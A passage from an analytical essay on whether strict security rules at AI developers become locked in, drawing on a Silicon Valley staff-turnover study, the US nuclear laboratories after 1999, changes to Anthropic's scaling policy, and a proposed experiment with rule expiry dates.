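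If AI research behaves similarly, a developer that stops compartmentalizing its research might soon see the results in its products, but its researchers might keep working on the topics they chose when others were closed to them. The comparison is loose, because the government issued the patent orders, which also took away the firms' chance to profit from their inventions.

### Changing the rules in young technology firms

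Lifting strict rules changes how a company manages people, and such changes can themselves be disruptive. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied staff turnover at 101 young technology firms in Silicon Valley between 1991 and 1995. They asked each founder how he or she had originally meant to select employees, keep them and control their work. They asked the current chief executive the same questions about the present and counted how many of the three answers had changed.

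The table shows what their simplest regression implies for a typical firm. The last column assumes that turnover stays constant.

| Answers that changed | Staff leaving each year | Original staff left after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 1 | 11 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 2 | 15 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 3 | 21 per cent | 39 per cent |

Baron and colleagues report a gap in turnover of only 3.9 percentage points between no change and three changes, but this looks like a mistake. Their regression predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two roots. Squaring each root first and then subtracting gives about 14 points. The effect per change was nearly the same after they controlled for factors such as the firm's size, age and funding.

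Turnover also varied with the direction of the change. It was higher in the 16 firms that moved to bureaucracy (control through formal procedures) from a looser or mixed model than in firms that had always been bureaucratic. One firm moved from bureaucracy to the informal engineering culture common in Silicon Valley, and it had lower turnover. That is encouraging for a developer that wants to relax its rules, but a single firm is weak evidence.

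Firms that had been bureaucratic from the start kept their employees about as well as any other firms. Baron and colleagues suspect that their founders had planned for growth and hired people who could live with procedures. That explanation is consistent with the worry about recruits who tolerate restrictions. Still, of nine firms in the wider sample that began with bureaucracy or something close to it, three had moved to another model by the time of the interviews.

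Most of the people who left after a change seem to have been long-serving staff. For each answer that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower. So a developer that tightens its rules and later restores the old ones may have lost many of the people who knew how to work under them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study couldn't date the changes and some firms may have changed their approach because people were already leaving. Baron and colleagues call their findings "suggestive, not definitive". *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) later examined the survival and financial value of young Silicon Valley firms. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), changing the employment model did more damage than replacing the founding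 chief executive with an outsider. A developer that switches strict rules on and off might then go through the disruption twice, which is a reason to be careful about keeping that option open.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories after 1999

The US nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer match in that their scientists work on dangerous technology and could find jobs elsewhere. In 1999, after allegations that China had obtained American warhead designs, the government restricted foreign visitors to the laboratories and began giving lie-detector tests to many of their staff. Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist, who spent nine months in jail before prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him.

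Official reviews described the damage. In September 2000, the former members of Congress Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton reported that morale and productivity at Los Alamos had suffered badly, and blamed the Lee case, a wildfire and an investigation into missing hard drives. In 2002, a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that the Energy Department's security practices could harm both its science and its security. In 2012, a National Research Council committee found that trust between the laboratories and the agency overseeing them had broken down.

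I don't think anyone can trace the mistrust of 2012 to the crackdown of 1999 with much confidence, because new problems kept occurring in the years between. In July 2004, for example, Los Alamos stopped most of its work when an inventory suggested that two classified disks were missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The reviews also relied largely on accounts from people at the laboratories, and didn't compare recruitment there with recruitment at similar laboratories without the restrictions.

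The department did drop at least one of the rules. In 2002 a National Academies panel judged lie-detector tests too inaccurate for screening employees, and in 2006 the department stopped using them for routine screening. The change came four years after the panel's finding, in an organisation with no competitor about to overtake it.

### How easily AI companies loosen their promises

AI companies have been quicker to loosen security commitments, at least on paper. AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard on insiders at the last minute, and the dates are consistent with that. Anthropic's policy already excluded sophisticated insiders. A revision that took effect on 14 May 2025 excluded people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, and the company announced eight days later that the ASL-3 protections were active. We can't tell the motive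 from the timing. AI Lab Watch points out that the exception probably covers many people, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gets the same access.

The new Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 was a bigger change, but the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause with stricter conditions, including that OpenAI announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

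I think Anthropic's two changes are weaker evidence than they seem about rules that researchers already work under. Both concerned promises, and neither required the company to dismantle a control it was using. Nobody had built tools around these promises or got used to working under them. A release date or a capability threshold also forces managers to make a decision, whereas nobody may ever have to decide whether to keep an approval rule that takes 20 minutes of every researcher's day, or about 4 per cent of their working time.

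OpenAI's restart of its paused jobs in 2026 is a better example of a company removing a restriction that was actually burdening it, though it restarted the jobs under new restrictions.

### When loose habits are the ones that stick

Path dependence can also keep a company insecure. A young AI developer lets researchers install whatever software they like, share results freely and use the newest model for everything. Each of these choices makes the next one easier and strict security harder to add.

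Suppose, for example, that researchers bring in 200 new outside software packages a year, and a security team can vet or replace 300 a year. If the team starts after one year and researchers keep adding packages, it catches up in two years. If it starts after five years, it needs ten years, or three years and four months if researchers stop adding packages. Replacing popular packages with in-house versions doesn't fully solve the problem, because fewer people have used the new code and found its flaws.

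Changing how staff work is harder still. If a security team presents researchers with a finished system, it can expect many requests for exceptions from people who can no longer do their jobs. According to AI Lab Watch, reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. In the Silicon Valley study, firms that moved to formal control lost more employees than firms that had used it from the start.

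Adopting security rules early can therefore save money later. Suppose modest rules today would slow a developer by 5 per cent for two years, a total delay of 1.2 months, but would spare it three months of disruption if it ever needed strict security. That benefit alone would justify the rules if the chance of needing strict security were above 40 per cent.

### Which lock-in is stronger

I suspect that loose habits last longer than strict ones at a company in a close race, and that the reverse is true in a government programme. A company that keeps a useless rule falls behind, and its managers have a reason to find out why. A government office seldom has a rival to compare itself with. Sydow and colleagues discuss a similar argument from political science, that political institutions get locked in more easily than markets because they face weaker pressure to correct mistakes. If governments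 start setting security rules for AI developers, as some of the proposals described earlier would have them do, I'd worry much more about rules that nobody removes.

A developer could test this guess by recording four dates for each control: when it decided to add the control, when the control was working, when the reason for it ended, and when staff were back to their old pace. If removal regularly takes longer than adoption did, strict security is harder to undo than lax security. To show path dependence rather than delay, the developer would also have to show that a better arrangement was available and that older controls were harder to remove than similar newer ones.

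The wartime secrecy orders suggest an experiment with expiry dates. A developer could randomly divide its less critical rules into two equal groups. Rules in the first group would stay in force until somebody cancelled them, and rules in the second would end after a year unless somebody renewed them and gave a reason. If the survival rates were 90 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, about 32 rules in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. RAND lists 262 controls for SL3 alone, so a large developer should be able to find enough rules.

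After a rule ends, the company can check separately whether the habits persist by counting how often people still ask for permission they no longer need and how many results they share outside their own team. If caution persists only because each team is waiting for the others, setting a date for everyone to start sharing again may be enough to end it. If people have become skilled at working the restricted way, Sydow and colleagues would expect an announcement to do little, and the company would have to accept a slower period while people relearn.
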